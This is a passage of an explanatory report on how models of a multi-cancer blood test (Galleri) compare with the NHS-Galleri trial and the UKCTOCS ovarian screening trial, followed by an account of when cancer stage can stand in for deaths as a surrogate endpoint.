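The assumption can also fail because one organ can develop several kinds of cancer. Owens, Gogebakan and colleagues (2023), in *Short Term Endpoints for Cancer Screening Trials*, divided ovarian cancer into a less aggressive and a more aggressive type. The aggressive type made up about 85% of late-stage cases but only a third of early-stage ones. When screening finds a cancer early that would otherwise have been found late, a model that ignores type assigns the patient the average risk of death for early-stage ovarian cancer, 2.4% a year. The risk for the aggressive type at an early stage is 4.1% a year.

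The researchers then predicted the effect of a 30% fall in late-stage cancer, with and without accounting for type. Their inputs imply a fall in ovarian cancer deaths of about 21% when the model ignores type and 18% when it includes type, so ignoring type overstated the benefit by 15%. For prostate cancer, they used grade, a measure of how abnormal the cells look, instead of type. The predicted fall in deaths was about 13% without grade and 10% with it, an overstatement of 31%.

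The prostate result is less certain because some low-grade tumours may become high-grade over time. Finding those early could change their grade as well as their stage, so the true benefit might lie between the two predictions. The error could also be very small for cancers with few aggressive cases. But the interception model could have the same problem, since it sorts cancers mainly by organ. The company-funded cost-effectiveness model splits breast cancer into two types but treats ovarian and prostate cancer as one type each. Sasieni and colleagues argue that their scenarios for DNA-shedding cancers account for some of these differences.

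### How errors combine

The number of deaths averted is a product, so errors in its factors multiply. The table shows the invented example recalculated with lower survival, fewer cancers caught, or both. Percentages are shares of the 90 deaths expected without the test.

| Survival of patients whose cancers the test catches | 40 cancers caught | 20 cancers caught |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 deaths averted (22%) | 10 deaths averted (11%) |
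| 35% | 10 deaths averted (11%) | 5 deaths averted (6%) |

Each error alone halves the benefit, and together they cut it by three quarters. An error in the other direction, such as leaving out the benefit of finding smaller tumours within a stage, would offset part of the loss.

The two errors could also have the same cause. If the tumours that shed the most DNA grow fastest, the test will catch fewer of them in time, and the patients whose cancers it does catch will gain less. Suppose each input has a one in ten chance of being as bad as in the table. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both is one in a hundred, but with a shared cause it could be as high as one in ten. A probabilistic analysis that draws each input separately would make the worst outcome look much rarer than it is. NICE therefore asks modellers to consider evidence of such correlations.

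Errors can also carry over into other work. In *Modelled impact of a multi-cancer early detection screening programme on cancer treatment* (2026), Ellis, Eversfield and colleagues used modelled numbers of cancers at each stage to estimate how screening would change the use of surgery, radiotherapy and drugs. If the test moves fewer cancers to an earlier stage than the model predicts, those estimates will also be wrong.

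### Planning research and setting policy

The modellers defend their work by arguing that someone has to decide which trials to run before there are any results. Sasieni and colleagues presented their estimates as support for launching NHS-Galleri, a randomised trial of the test in England. They expected the results to show whether parts of the model needed to change. If the model matched the results, researchers could use it to study options the trial hadn't tested, such as other age limits or longer gaps between tests. *Cost-Effectiveness of a Multicancer Early Detection Test in the US* similarly defends modelling as a way to generate hypotheses and identify which inputs most need research.

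Critics accept much of this. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a modelling study of a multi-cancer early detection test*, the epidemiologist Paul Pharoah said that simulations can help to evaluate a test's potential impact, but that they depend heavily on their assumptions and can't show whether screening lowers mortality. Mandrik and colleagues also see value in predictive models for planning research. They object to using the same models for policy, because a decision about a national programme should take account of trial data, which no existing MCED model can incorporate.

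The Galleri models start from assumed sojourn times and calculate how many cancers the test will find. To learn from a trial, modellers need to work backwards, estimating the sojourn times that best explain the cancers found in each round and those diagnosed between rounds. Researchers have long done this for single cancers, including with data from CT screening for lung cancer.

Working backwards is hard because different combinations of sojourn time and sensitivity can fit the same data. Suppose 100 people a year develop a cancer that will later cause symptoms, and the first round of screening finds 160 cancers. The average sojourn time could be four years with a test sensitivity of 40%, or two years with a sensitivity of 80%. Data from later rounds help to distinguish these possibilities, but the cases in an MCED trial are spread over many types of cancer, and some types will have very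 few. Mandrik and colleagues therefore expect modellers to need outside evidence as well as trial results.

Newer models include some of this uncertainty. *Benefit and Burden of Multi-Cancer Detection* (Meester, Dunnewind and colleagues), a November 2026 conference abstract from the test maker Freenome and its collaborators, fitted tumour growth to randomised trials for cancers that already have screening tests, but had to impute it for other cancers. It predicts that annual testing would reduce late-stage diagnoses by 42% (95% interval 38% to 47%) and deaths by 29% (26% to 32%). Those intervals reflect uncertainty about how cancers develop and how well the test performs, but the abstract doesn't mention varying the stage-shift assumption. An independent model, *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* (Gogebakan, Lange and colleagues, 2025), also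 varies sojourn times and sensitivity but bases its estimate of deaths on the usual difference in survival between early and late stages.

Trial data on cancer stage can correct the first half of these models, but testing the stage-shift assumption requires data on deaths. Mandrik and colleagues warned that NHS-Galleri might not have enough data on deaths when it reported its main result, the number of late-stage cancers.

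## Did an accurate blood test reduce late-stage cancer?

NHS-Galleri is the first randomised trial of an MCED test. It is also the first screening trial with late-stage incidence as its main outcome, so it directly tests the models' first step, from accuracy to stage shift. After three annual rounds of testing, late-stage cancer was about as common in the tested group as in the untested group.

### How the trial worked

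*Cell-Free DNA–Based Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test in an Asymptomatic Screening Population* (Neal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) sets out the trial's design. The researchers invited about 1.5 million people aged 50 to 77 in eight regions of England, and 142,250 took part. None had been diagnosed with or treated for cancer in the previous three years, and none was being investigated for it. Everyone gave blood at the start. The researchers randomly chose half of the participants to have their blood tested with Galleri and stored the other half's samples. They invited both groups back for two more annual samples, and 88% gave the third sample.

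Nurses phoned participants who tested positive and referred them for urgent NHS investigation. The other participants didn't learn which group they were in, so people with a negative result had no reason to ignore symptoms. Both groups kept their usual NHS screening, and researchers got the diagnoses from the national cancer registry.

The primary endpoint was the rate of stage III and IV cancers of 12 types, which together cause more than 60% of cancer deaths. They are cancers of the lung, bowel, pancreas, liver and bile duct, stomach, oesophagus, head and neck, ovary, bladder and anus, plus lymphoma and myeloma. If late-stage cancers of these types fell significantly, the statisticians would test for a fall in late-stage cancer across all staged cancers except prostate, and then across all staged cancers. If not, formal testing would stop.

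The trial's entry in ISRCTN (2021), a public trial registry, did not list the 12 cancer types until April 2026. But Gogebakan and colleagues had modelled the 12-cancer endpoint in October 2025, so the choice was public before the results were. GRAIL paid for the trial and shared responsibility for its design, conduct and analysis with an academic trials unit.

### What the modellers expected

GRAIL's modellers simulated the trial beforehand to decide how many people it needed. In the scenario they considered most likely, late-stage cancers of the 12 types would fall by about 20%. They calculated that a trial of about 140,000 people would have at least a 90% chance of detecting the expected effect.

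In their independent model, Gogebakan and colleagues varied how long cancers are detectable before diagnosis, how much of that time cancers spend at a late stage, and how well the test detects early-stage cancers.

| Average time detectable | Of which at a late stage | Early-stage sensitivity | Late-stage cancers at 3 years | Cancer deaths at 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | Same as in the case-control study | 23% fewer | 9% fewer |
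| 2 years | 6 months | Half | 20% fewer | 8% fewer |
| 2 years | 1 year | Half | 6% fewer | 6% fewer |

In the third scenario, late-stage diagnoses rise at first, and the test group does worse than the unscreened group until a year after the second test, because screening finds late-stage cancers as well as early ones. Suppose doctors diagnose 300 late-stage cancers a year per 100,000 people, which is close to the rate in the trial, and that these cancers spend an average of one year at a late stage before diagnosis. At any moment, 300 people then have an undiagnosed late-stage cancer. Without the test, doctors would find about 190 of these cancers within a year, so a test that found all 300 on the first day would add about 110 late-stage diagnoses to the first year's total. If the average time were six months, 150 people would have an undiagnosed late-stage cancer at any moment, and the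 test would add only about 20 diagnoses.

These extra diagnoses are cancers that would have turned up later in the control group. That is why the third scenario has by far the smallest fall in late-stage cancers, even though deaths fall almost as much as in the other scenarios.

### The result

GRAIL presented the full results at a conference in May 2026, and Sasieni and colleagues published them in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in September. Doctors diagnosed late-stage cancer of the 12 types in 706 people in the test group and 688 in the control group. The table gives rate ratios (the rate in the test group divided by the rate in the control group) with 95% intervals. A ratio below 1 means fewer cancers in the test group.

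| | Stages III and IV | Stage IV alone |
|---|---|---|
| All three rounds | 1.03 (0.92 to 1.14) | 0.86 (0.74 to 1.00) |
| First round | 1.19 (0.98 to 1.43) | 0.91 (0.71 to 1.18) |
| Second round | 0.95 (0.77 to 1.17) | 0.78 (0.57 to 1.06) |
| Third round | 0.88 (0.73 to 1.07) | 0.74 (0.57 to 0.95) |

The interval for the primary endpoint runs from an 8% fall to a 14% rise. It is compatible with Gogebakan and colleagues' 6% scenario, but excludes their other two and the 20% fall in the trial's design. Their model left out myeloma and assumed that everyone took every test, but neither difference from the trial looks large enough to explain the gap. The rise in the first round also fits the 6% scenario best. However, the result is equally compatible with no effect, so it doesn't confirm the 6% figure.

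Sasieni and colleagues' English model predicted 40% to 49% fewer late-stage diagnoses. That prediction isn't directly comparable with the trial's total, because it leaves out the first round of testing and the total includes it. The closest match in the trial is the third round, when there were 12% fewer late-stage cancers. The most favourable end of the interval around that estimate is a 27% fall, which is still smaller than the model predicted.

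In their report on the trial, Sasieni and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation used to design it "projected a larger and quicker stage shift than observed". They say the modellers had little evidence about how long cancers stay undiagnosed or when they start to release detectable DNA. Later versions of the simulation allow for a wider range of sojourn times and lower sensitivity.

### Why accuracy did not carry over

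The test was as reliable as expected at giving negative results to people without cancer. Neal, Dolly and colleagues (2026) report in *Nature Medicine* that its specificity in the trial was 99.55%, compared with 99.5% in the case-control study that supplied the models' accuracy figures. Of the people who tested positive, 52% had cancer.

Sensitivity was much lower than in the case-control study. PATHFINDER, an earlier study of 6,662 Americans, had shown signs of this. The AAFP, an association of family doctors, lists the test's sensitivity in that study as 28.9%.

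| Study | Sensitivity, all cancers | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Case-control study | 51.5% | 99.5% |
| PATHFINDER | 28.9% | 99.1% |
| PATHFINDER 2 | 39.3% | 99.64% |
| NHS-Galleri, first round | 37.2% | 99.56% |
| NHS-Galleri, second round | 27.1% | 99.60% |
| NHS-Galleri, third round | 26.7% | 99.50% |

Over all three rounds of NHS-Galleri, sensitivity was 30.7% for all cancers and 54.7% for the 12 types in the primary endpoint.

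Case-control studies tend to overstate how sensitive a test will be in screening because their patients give blood after diagnosis, often when the cancer has already grown enough to cause symptoms. A screening test has to find the same cancers months or years earlier, when they release less DNA. The best evidence comes from a study that ran Galleri on stored blood from people who later developed cancer. Gogebakan and colleagues report that the test detected 15.2% of the cancers a year before diagnosis and 6% two years before. They therefore assumed that cancers are detectable for only one or two years. They also halved early-stage sensitivity in two of their scenarios because other screening studies had found lower sensitivity than case-control studies.

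Overall sensitivity also depends on the mix of cancers. In NHS-Galleri, sensitivity ranged from 2.5% for melanoma to 88.9% for cancers of the liver and bile duct. Prostate cancer, breast cancer and melanoma made up 55% of the cancers the test missed. A case-control study in which these three made up a smaller share of cases than in the general population would give a higher overall sensitivity, even if the test's sensitivity for each type were the same in both groups.

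Even the trial's figures reflect more than the test's accuracy. They measure what Neal and colleagues call episode sensitivity, which is the share of cancers diagnosed within 12 months of a blood sample that the test had flagged. A cancer that began after the sample counts as a miss, which makes the test look worse. But the test also finds cancers that would otherwise have been diagnosed after the 12 months, which makes it look better. Suppose 100 cancers would have been diagnosed within a year without the test, and the test detects 30 of them. If it also finds 20 that would have surfaced later, episode sensitivity is 50 out of 120, or 42%, instead of 30%. The first round had the largest backlog of these later cancers, which helps to explain why sensitivity was highest then.

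The test was also best at finding cancers that were already advanced, which count as much towards sensitivity as early ones. Of the 937 people whose cancers the test found, 39% had stage I or II disease, compared with 67% of those whose cancers it missed.

The modellers' most important input, sensitivity at each stage, is still missing. Neal and colleagues didn't calculate it because a cancer can progress between the blood test and the diagnosis, so the recorded stage may be later than the stage at the time of the test.

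### Stage III up, stage IV down

Within the late-stage total, the test group had more people with stage III cancer than the control group (360 versus 287) but fewer with stage IV (341 versus 394). The researchers counted each person once, at the highest stage recorded.

GRAIL (2026) put the fall in stage IV cancers in the headline of its press release. Harpal Kumar, the company's chief scientific officer, attributed the rise in stage III partly to cancers that would otherwise have reached stage IV. He also said that many cancers like those the test had found were still undiagnosed in the control group, where he expected more late-stage cases to appear over time. The investigators give similar explanations, but only as possibilities. The first explanation seems insufficient by itself, because even if all 53 "missing" stage IV cancers had moved to stage III, 20 of the 73 extra stage III cancers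 would remain unexplained.

Finding a cancer at stage III instead of stage IV could matter a great deal to patients, although it doesn't change the primary endpoint. GRAIL cites five-year survival in England of 64.2% for stage III bowel cancer and 11.0% for stage IV. For oesophageal cancer, the figures are 24.7% and 6.2%. Patients whose cancers the test finds earlier would gain that much only if the stage-shift assumption holds.

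In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to press release from Grail on full results*, Richard Houlston, a geneticist at the Institute of Cancer Research in London, said that Grail had misrepresented the overall picture by leading with a secondary result. He added that chance could explain some of the findings and that the company's account of stage III was "entirely speculative". Nitzan Rosenfeld, who directs a cancer institute at the university where some of the trial's researchers work, found the trend across rounds exciting but called it an untested possibility. He also warned about "moving the goal posts" when interpreting results in hindsight.

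It is uncertain whether the fall in stage IV cancers is real. The researchers had chosen it in advance as a key secondary outcome, and a test that finds many stage III cancers could plausibly prevent some from reaching stage IV. But the interval for the 12 types runs from 0.744 to 0.998, so it only just excludes no effect. If the test made no difference to stage IV, chance alone would produce a gap this large a little less than one time in 20. The registry lists 17 secondary outcomes, some with several parts, which makes it more likely that at least one would show such a gap by chance. Because the trial missed its primary endpoint, its rules also ruled out formal tests of the others. Across all staged cancers, the ratio for stage IV was 0.89, with an interval of 0.79 to 1.01, which includes no effect.

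The evidence that the benefit grows with each round is weaker. For the 12 types, the stage IV ratio fell from 0.91 in the first round to 0.74 in the third. The third-round ratio was 0.81 times the first, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.57 to 1.17 derived from the published intervals, so chance could easily account for the change. Across all staged cancers, the ratio didn't improve between the second round (0.78) and the third (0.80).

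For stages III and IV combined, the improvement after the first round is harder to attribute to chance, and clearing a backlog would produce such an improvement. But the third round also benefited from longer follow-up, a median of 17 months after the test compared with 12 after each of the others. The test had already found many of the late-stage cancers that would otherwise have surfaced in the extra months, and no fourth test added new ones. If late-stage cancers go undiagnosed for an average of a year and the test finds them all, this effect alone would reduce the third-round ratio to about 0.91, even if no cancer was caught at an earlier stage. The second round's ratio of 0.95 may be a better guide.

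GRAIL also says that adding Galleri increased cancer detection by screening fourfold. That figure is correct, but it describes how cancers were found rather than how many people were diagnosed. Screening of any kind found cancer in 1,173 people in the test group and 290 in the control group, while the total number of people diagnosed was only 7% higher in the test group (3,637 versus 3,400). The test group also had fewer emergency diagnoses (225 versus 286), which may be a more meaningful benefit, since patients diagnosed in an emergency tend to do worse even with the same cancer at the same stage.

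### Decisions now and results to come

In an editorial published alongside the trial, the answer to whether the test was ready for population-wide screening was "an unambiguous 'no'", as quoted by Levin-Scherz (2026) in the newsletter *Employer Coverage*. A day after the results appeared, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) were more favourable. They voted 10 to 0 that the test is safe, 6 to 4 that it is effective, and 7 to 2, with one abstention, that its benefits outweigh its risks, according to GRAIL's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026). They also warned that it was far from clear how well the technology works, according to AP's *FDA panel endorses first-of-a-kind cancer blood test from Grail* (2026). The FDA doesn't have to follow their advice and had not yet made its decision at the time of the vote.

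The researchers will look at cancer stage again in 2027 with another 12 months of data, according to NHS-Galleri's *What happens next?* (2026). If Kumar is right, late-stage diagnoses in the control group should catch up with those in the screened group. The extra year will also make any difference between the groups harder to detect, because cancers that develop after the last test will add about the same number of cases to each.

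To measure overdiagnosis, the researchers plan to test the control group's stored first samples and compare people who would have tested positive at the start with those in the tested group who did. If the test finds only cancers that would have come to light anyway, the number of diagnoses in the two groups should converge. If it also finds harmless cancers, the people who were tested should continue to have more diagnoses.

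Results on deaths will take longer. Sasieni and colleagues plan to compare deaths between the trial groups three and six years after the final visits, in about 2027 and 2030. The ISRCTN entry also lists an estimate of deaths seven years after randomisation, modelled from the cancers diagnosed in the first three to four years. The trial was designed to be large enough to detect a fall in late-stage cancer, so even the 2030 analysis could miss a modest effect on deaths.

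## Did fewer advanced ovarian cancers mean fewer deaths?

NHS-Galleri's results on deaths are not yet available, but an older trial provides some evidence on the models' second step, from stage to deaths. In the UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening (UKCTOCS), one screening method led to more diagnoses at stage I and fewer at stage IV. After a median follow-up of 16.3 years, the method had not significantly reduced deaths from ovarian cancer.

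That does not refute the stage-shift assumption, because the shift was so small that deaths would hardly have fallen even if the assumption were true.

### The trial and its result

Ovarian cancer seemed a good candidate for screening. More than 90% of women diagnosed at stage I survive at least five years, compared with 27% at stage III and 13% at stage IV. Most women are diagnosed at a late stage.

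Between 2001 and 2005, researchers recruited postmenopausal women aged 50 to 74 in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and the final analysis covers 202,562 of them. A quarter had a yearly blood test for CA125, a protein that many ovarian tumours release. An algorithm called ROCA compared each result with the woman's earlier ones, and a suspicious rise led to a repeat test and an ultrasound scan. Another quarter had only a yearly ultrasound scan, and the remaining half had no screening. Screening stopped at the end of 2011, after a median of eight rounds, and researchers followed the women through national registries until June 2020. A committee that didn't know which group a woman was in determined the stage of her cancer and the cause of her death.

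The table compares the blood-test group with the unscreened group, using results from *Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up* (Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues, 2021). The unscreened group's counts are roughly halved to match the 50,625 women in the blood-test group. The percentages allow for small differences in follow-up.

| | No screening | Blood test, then ultrasound | Change (95% interval) |
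|---|---|---|---|
| Stage I | 106 | 155 | +47.2% (19.7 to 81.1) |
| Stage II | 36 | 42 | +15.9% (−20.7 to 69.4) |
| Stage III | 255 | 242 | −4.4% (−18.0 to 11.4) |
| Stage IV | 104 | 78 | −24.5% (−41.8 to −2.0) |
| Stages III and IV | 359 | 320 | −10.2% (−21.3 to 2.4) |
| Deaths from ovarian cancer | 309 | 296 | −4% (−17 to 10) |

Of the 50,625 women with screening, 296 died of ovarian cancer, compared with 619 of the 101,314 without. Overdiagnosis doesn't explain the result, since a similar share of women in each group were diagnosed with cancer.

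A difference of a dozen deaths means little in a trial of this size. In the group that had ultrasound alone, cancers showed no sign of a shift to earlier stages, yet 291 women died of ovarian cancer, slightly fewer than in the group where stage did shift.

Screening also did some harm. For every cancer that the blood test and ultrasound detected, about two women had surgery that found no cancer.

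### What economists made of the interim data

Five years earlier, the trial had looked more promising. *Ovarian cancer screening and mortality in the UK Collaborative Trial* (Jacobs, Menon and colleagues, 2016) reported 15% fewer deaths from ovarian cancer in the blood-test group by the end of 2014. The result was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from a 30% fall to a 3% rise. But the gap seemed to be growing, from 8% in the first seven years to 23% in the next seven. The difference was significant in a planned analysis that excluded women who already had ovarian cancer when the trial began.

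A delayed benefit is plausible. Women join a screening trial without a cancer diagnosis, and at least half of the ovarian cancer deaths in the unscreened group came more than eight years after joining. Jacobs and colleagues therefore expected the gap to widen. But in *Ovarian cancer screening trial a tantalising result* (2015), Cancer Research UK, one of the trial's funders, said there wasn't enough evidence for a national screening programme and advised women against buying the ROCA test, which was already on sale privately.

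Economists then had to assume what would happen to the gap after 2014. *The cost-effectiveness of screening for ovarian cancer* (Menon, McGuire and colleagues, 2017) calculated the cost per year of life gained, first over the trial period alone and then over 25 years, roughly the remaining life expectancy of a 60-year-old woman.

| | Extra cost per woman | Life gained per woman | Cost per life year gained |
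|---|---|---|---|
| Trial period | £256 | 0.0028 years (1 day) | £91,452 |
| Extrapolated to 25 years | £427 | 0.0142 years (5 days) | £30,033 |

With extrapolation, the cost came close to the £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY that NICE normally accepts, but four fifths of the gain came from years not yet observed.

Menon and colleagues built a second model, which gave £46,922 per QALY. Its probabilistic analysis varied only the price of the blood test, so the results stayed between £45,030 and £61,134. The range didn't reflect the possibility that screening saved no lives, although the trial's own interval included it. The researchers did say in their conclusions that any recommendation would depend on longer follow-up confirming the benefit.

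A separate model, in *Cost-effectiveness of screening for ovarian cancer amongst postmenopausal women* (Kearns, Chilcott and colleagues, 2016), was far more optimistic, with a lifetime cost of £8,864 per QALY. It projected the widening gap in deaths forward, which lowered the share of women who would eventually die of ovarian cancer from 3.19% to 1.41%, a 56% reduction compared with the 15% reported in the trial. Over the first 11 years alone, screening in the same model cost more than no screening and produced fewer QALYs, because the harms of treating healthy women and of treating cancers sooner outweighed the benefit of the few deaths prevented.

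Kearns and colleagues handled the uncertainty better than most of the modellers discussed. They tried other ways of extending the curves, which raised the cost to as much as £36,769 per QALY. They also tested a version in which the benefit faded over time. They identified the long-term effect on deaths as the largest source of doubt about the decision, and estimated that four more years of follow-up would be worth about £5 million.

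After further follow-up, the benefit shrank from 15% to 4%. Part of the drop came from a change in definitions. Pathologists had reclassified most cancers of the peritoneum, the lining of the abdomen, as ovarian or tubal, and including these lowered the interim figure to 11%. The rest came from new deaths. From 2015 onwards, the death rate from ovarian cancer was 5% higher in the blood-test group than in the unscreened group, with an interval from 14% lower to 30% higher. This is hard to reconcile with a gap that keeps widening, but it is not an entirely fair test of the 25-year projection, which assumed that women would continue yearly screening.

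Both forecasts extrapolated an uncertain effect on deaths over time. They did not infer deaths from cancer stage, so their failure is only weak evidence about the stage-shift assumption.

### Was the shift too small, or the assumption wrong?

Menon and colleagues gave two explanations in their final report. One was that the fall in late-stage cancer was too small to save lives, especially as the number of women diagnosed at stage III, as most are, hardly changed. The other was that the cancers that screening caught at an earlier stage were probably aggressive ones that early treatment didn't cure. Only the second explanation contradicts the stage-shift assumption.

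In the blood-test group, 14.8% of women with stage I cancer died of it (23 of 155), compared with 9.4% in the unscreened group (20 of 212). Chance could explain a gap of that size. But if the gap is real, the stage I cancers that screening finds are deadlier than those that doctors find without it.

The published counts allow a rough check of this assumption. If it holds, women diagnosed at the same stage should die at the same rate in the blood-test group as in the unscreened group. The predicted deaths at each stage are then the number of cancers in the blood-test group multiplied by the unscreened group's death rate for that stage.

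| | Deaths if screening had no effect | Deaths predicted from stage | Deaths recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ovarian and tubal cancers | 309 | 283 | 296 |
| High-grade serous cancers diagnosed by the end of 2014 | 223 | 210 | 205 |

For all cancers together, the assumption predicts about 8% fewer deaths, and the trial recorded 4% fewer. That puts k, the fraction of the expected gain that patients get, at about a half. But the trial's interval for deaths runs from a 17% fall to a 10% rise, so k could be anywhere from about −1 to 2. The data are compatible with the assumption, with no benefit, and with twice the expected benefit.

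The second row covers high-grade serous cancer, the fast-growing type that causes nearly all deaths from ovarian cancer. The counts come from *Tumour stage, treatment, and survival of women with high-grade serous tubo-ovarian cancer* (Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues, 2023). Slightly fewer women died than the assumption predicts. At stage I, 48% of women whose cancers were found by screening died (13 of 27), almost the same as the 47% in the unscreened group (16 of 34).

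A different mix of tumours could therefore explain much of the higher death rate at stage I. High-grade serous cancers made up about 19% of stage I cancers in the unscreened group and 28% in the blood-test group. Owens and colleagues described this tumour-type problem. The UKCTOCS results show no sign that the assumption fails after accounting for tumour type, but the numbers are small and earlier diagnosis complicates the comparison.

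#### Surgery improved too

Stage was not the only intermediate measure that improved. Among women with high-grade serous cancer, Menon and colleagues found these differences:

| | No screening | Blood test, then ultrasound |
|---|---|---|
| Late-stage or unstaged at diagnosis | 86% | 75% |
| Surgery as first treatment | 42% | 61% |
| No visible tumour left after surgery | 30% | 46% |
| Combination chemotherapy as first-line treatment | 56% | 55% |

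Of these women, 21% in the blood-test group and 14% in the unscreened group had not died of the cancer 18 years after joining the trial. The difference was barely statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers counted deaths among everyone randomised. They concluded that ovarian screening trials should not use late-stage cancer or better treatment as a substitute for deaths.

The last row of the table points to another possible explanation. *Next steps in the early detection of ovarian cancer* (Bast, Han and colleagues, 2021) suggests that some women with early cancers may have had too little chemotherapy, which guidelines at the time left optional for the earliest high-grade serous cancers. But only 14 of the 259 women with high-grade serous cancer in the blood-test group had such early disease, so treating them better could not have changed the result much.

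Bast and colleagues also questioned how well the tests worked in practice. Some blood samples waited up to 56 hours for processing, which may have lowered CA125 readings. When experts reviewed 1,000 archived scans, they could identify the ovaries and fallopian tubes in only half. In a smaller American study of the same two-step method, 11 of 16 cancers were at stage I or II, a much higher share than in UKCTOCS. But that is very few cancers, and the study had no unscreened group.

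### A test can be accurate and still too late

The blood test and ultrasound were very accurate by the usual measure. Screening found 88% (152 of 172) of the high-grade serous cancers diagnosed during screening or within a year of a test, more than double Galleri's sensitivity for all cancers in PATHFINDER 2. But in the 2023 analysis, 107 of the 153 high-grade serous cancers found by screening were already at a late stage.

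*Can ovarian cancer screening work?* (Lange, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) explains how both can be true. It uses the cancers found at each screening round and between rounds to estimate how long high-grade serous cancer stays detectable. The estimate was 1.5 years at a late stage but only 0.29 years, or three and a half months, at an early stage. A version of the analysis that allowed for more uncertainty put the early-stage estimate at 0.34 years, with an interval of 0.24 to 0.59 years.

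If cancers spend an average of 0.29 years at an early stage, the formula given earlier implies that even a perfect yearly test would catch only 28% of them before they reached stage III. It would find most of the others during their year and a half at a late stage, before they caused symptoms. These late finds are why sensitivity can reach 88% even though screening finds so few cancers early.

More frequent tests should help, since by the same formula a perfect test every four months would catch 59%. *Evidence of Stage Shift in Women Diagnosed With Ovarian Cancer* describes a British study that tested 4,348 women at high risk this often. Of the 19 cancers diagnosed within a year of a test, 10 were at stage I or II, compared with only 1 of the 18 diagnosed after screening ended. The pattern fits a short window, but preventive surgery, not the tests, found 5 of the 10 early cancers. It would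 also be hard to persuade millions of women at ordinary risk to have three tests a year.

The length of the window depends on the test as well as the tumour. While UKCTOCS was still running, *The Preclinical Natural History of Serous Ovarian Cancer* (Brown and Palmer, 2009) estimated how long these cancers exist before anyone notices them. The estimate used studies of women with BRCA1 mutations, which are linked to ovarian cancer, who had their ovaries and fallopian tubes removed as a precaution. Pathologists found hidden serous cancers in 32 of the 406 women (7.9%). About 1.5% of similar women are diagnosed with the disease each year, so a cancer must stay hidden for about five years on average (dividing the unrounded percentages gives 5.1).

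For 4.3 of those years, the cancer is at an early stage. But for more than 90% of that time it is less than 0.9 centimetres across, and pathologists usually needed a microscope to find it. CA125 and ultrasound could therefore detect it for only a few months of its early stage. Brown and Palmer calculated that a yearly test would have to detect tumours of about half a centimetre to halve deaths within five years.

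#### What the reanalysis assumes

Lange and colleagues then simulated the whole trial, using the stage-shift assumption to estimate deaths based on stage. Their simulation predicted 7% fewer deaths from high-grade serous cancer by 2020, and the trial recorded 6.5% fewer.

The match shows that the assumption never implied a large fall in deaths. In the simulations, where the assumption holds by design, a trial like UKCTOCS had only a 15% chance of finding a statistically significant reduction by 2020. The trial was therefore likely to miss its goal even if the assumption was right. The match doesn't prove that it was right, because the trial's results are also compatible with no benefit.

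Lange and colleagues conclude that the main reason for the result was the short window, not the end of screening in 2011. But in their simulations, deaths would have fallen by 14% instead of 7% had screening continued until 2020, with a 49% chance of reaching significance, which suggests that stopping mattered too. Their estimate of the window also relies on the assumption that every cancer passes through a detectable early stage, and some may spread while they are still too small to find.

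A stronger test of the assumption would need a screening method that finds many more cancers at an earlier stage. In the simulations, deaths fall by about 20% if cancers are detectable at an early stage for a year and the test finds 70% of them during that time. If they are detectable at that stage for 18 months, deaths fall by about 25%. Either reduction would probably require finding the disease while it is still in the fallopian tube, where most high-grade serous cancers are thought to begin and where ultrasound can't detect them.

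## When can a surrogate replace the outcome?

UKCTOCS couldn't show whether fewer late-stage cancers mean fewer deaths, because screening shifted too few cancers to an earlier stage. Since the 1980s, statisticians have tried to define more generally when a surrogate can replace the outcome, and screening researchers have recently applied some of the resulting methods to decades of past trials.

### Prentice's criteria

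Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measure counts as a surrogate only if testing whether a treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the outcome. Prentice wrote the criteria in terms of death rates over time. In a simpler form, with Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome, the two main ones are:

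- P(T | S) ≠ P(T). The surrogate carries information about the outcome.
- P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S). Among people with the same value of the surrogate, the outcome doesn't depend on the treatment.

For cancer stage, the second criterion resembles the stage-shift assumption, but it is harder to meet if the surrogate records only whether someone has late-stage cancer. Suppose each group has 10,000 people, and cancer kills 80% of patients diagnosed late and 20% of those diagnosed early, with or without screening.

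| | No screening | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Late-stage cancers | 100 | 60 |
| Early-stage cancers | 100 | 140 |
| Deaths after a late-stage diagnosis | 80 | 48 |
| Cancer deaths among everyone else | 20 | 28 |

The stage-shift assumption holds here, and screening prevents 24 deaths. But among people without late-stage cancer, those who were screened are more likely to die of cancer (28 of 9,940) than those who were not (20 of 9,900), so late-stage cancer fails the criterion.

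Prentice's worked example was advanced breast cancer in mammography trials. "Advanced" has to be defined broadly enough that the cancers it excludes rarely kill, but narrowly enough that women with advanced cancer face the same risk whether or not they were screened.

Researchers also need data on deaths to check the second criterion, and a trial with enough deaths to do so no longer needs a surrogate. Comparing patients at the same stage loses the protection of randomisation, because screening changes who is in each stage. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about the concept of surrogates, but thought that one established for one mammography programme might work for variants of that programme.

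### Why a link between patients is not enough

Cancer registries show that patients diagnosed at a late stage are much more likely to die. This doesn't prove that an intervention will reduce deaths if it reduces late-stage cancer.

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from breast cancer treatment. Drugs taken before surgery sometimes leave no detectable tumour, which doctors call a complete response. An analysis of 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients found that those with a complete response had less than half the rate of later recurrence, progression or death (hazard ratio 0.44). Yet a drug's effect on complete responses barely predicted its effect on those later events, explaining only 3% of the variation (R² 0.03, 95% interval 0 to 0.25).

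Buyse and colleagues suggest three explanations for such a mismatch. A treatment can affect survival by another route, such as lethal side effects. Another factor, such as how aggressive the tumour is, can determine both the response and survival. Or doctors can react to the surrogate by giving stronger drugs after surgery to patients without a complete response, which narrows the gap in survival.

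### The surrogate paradox

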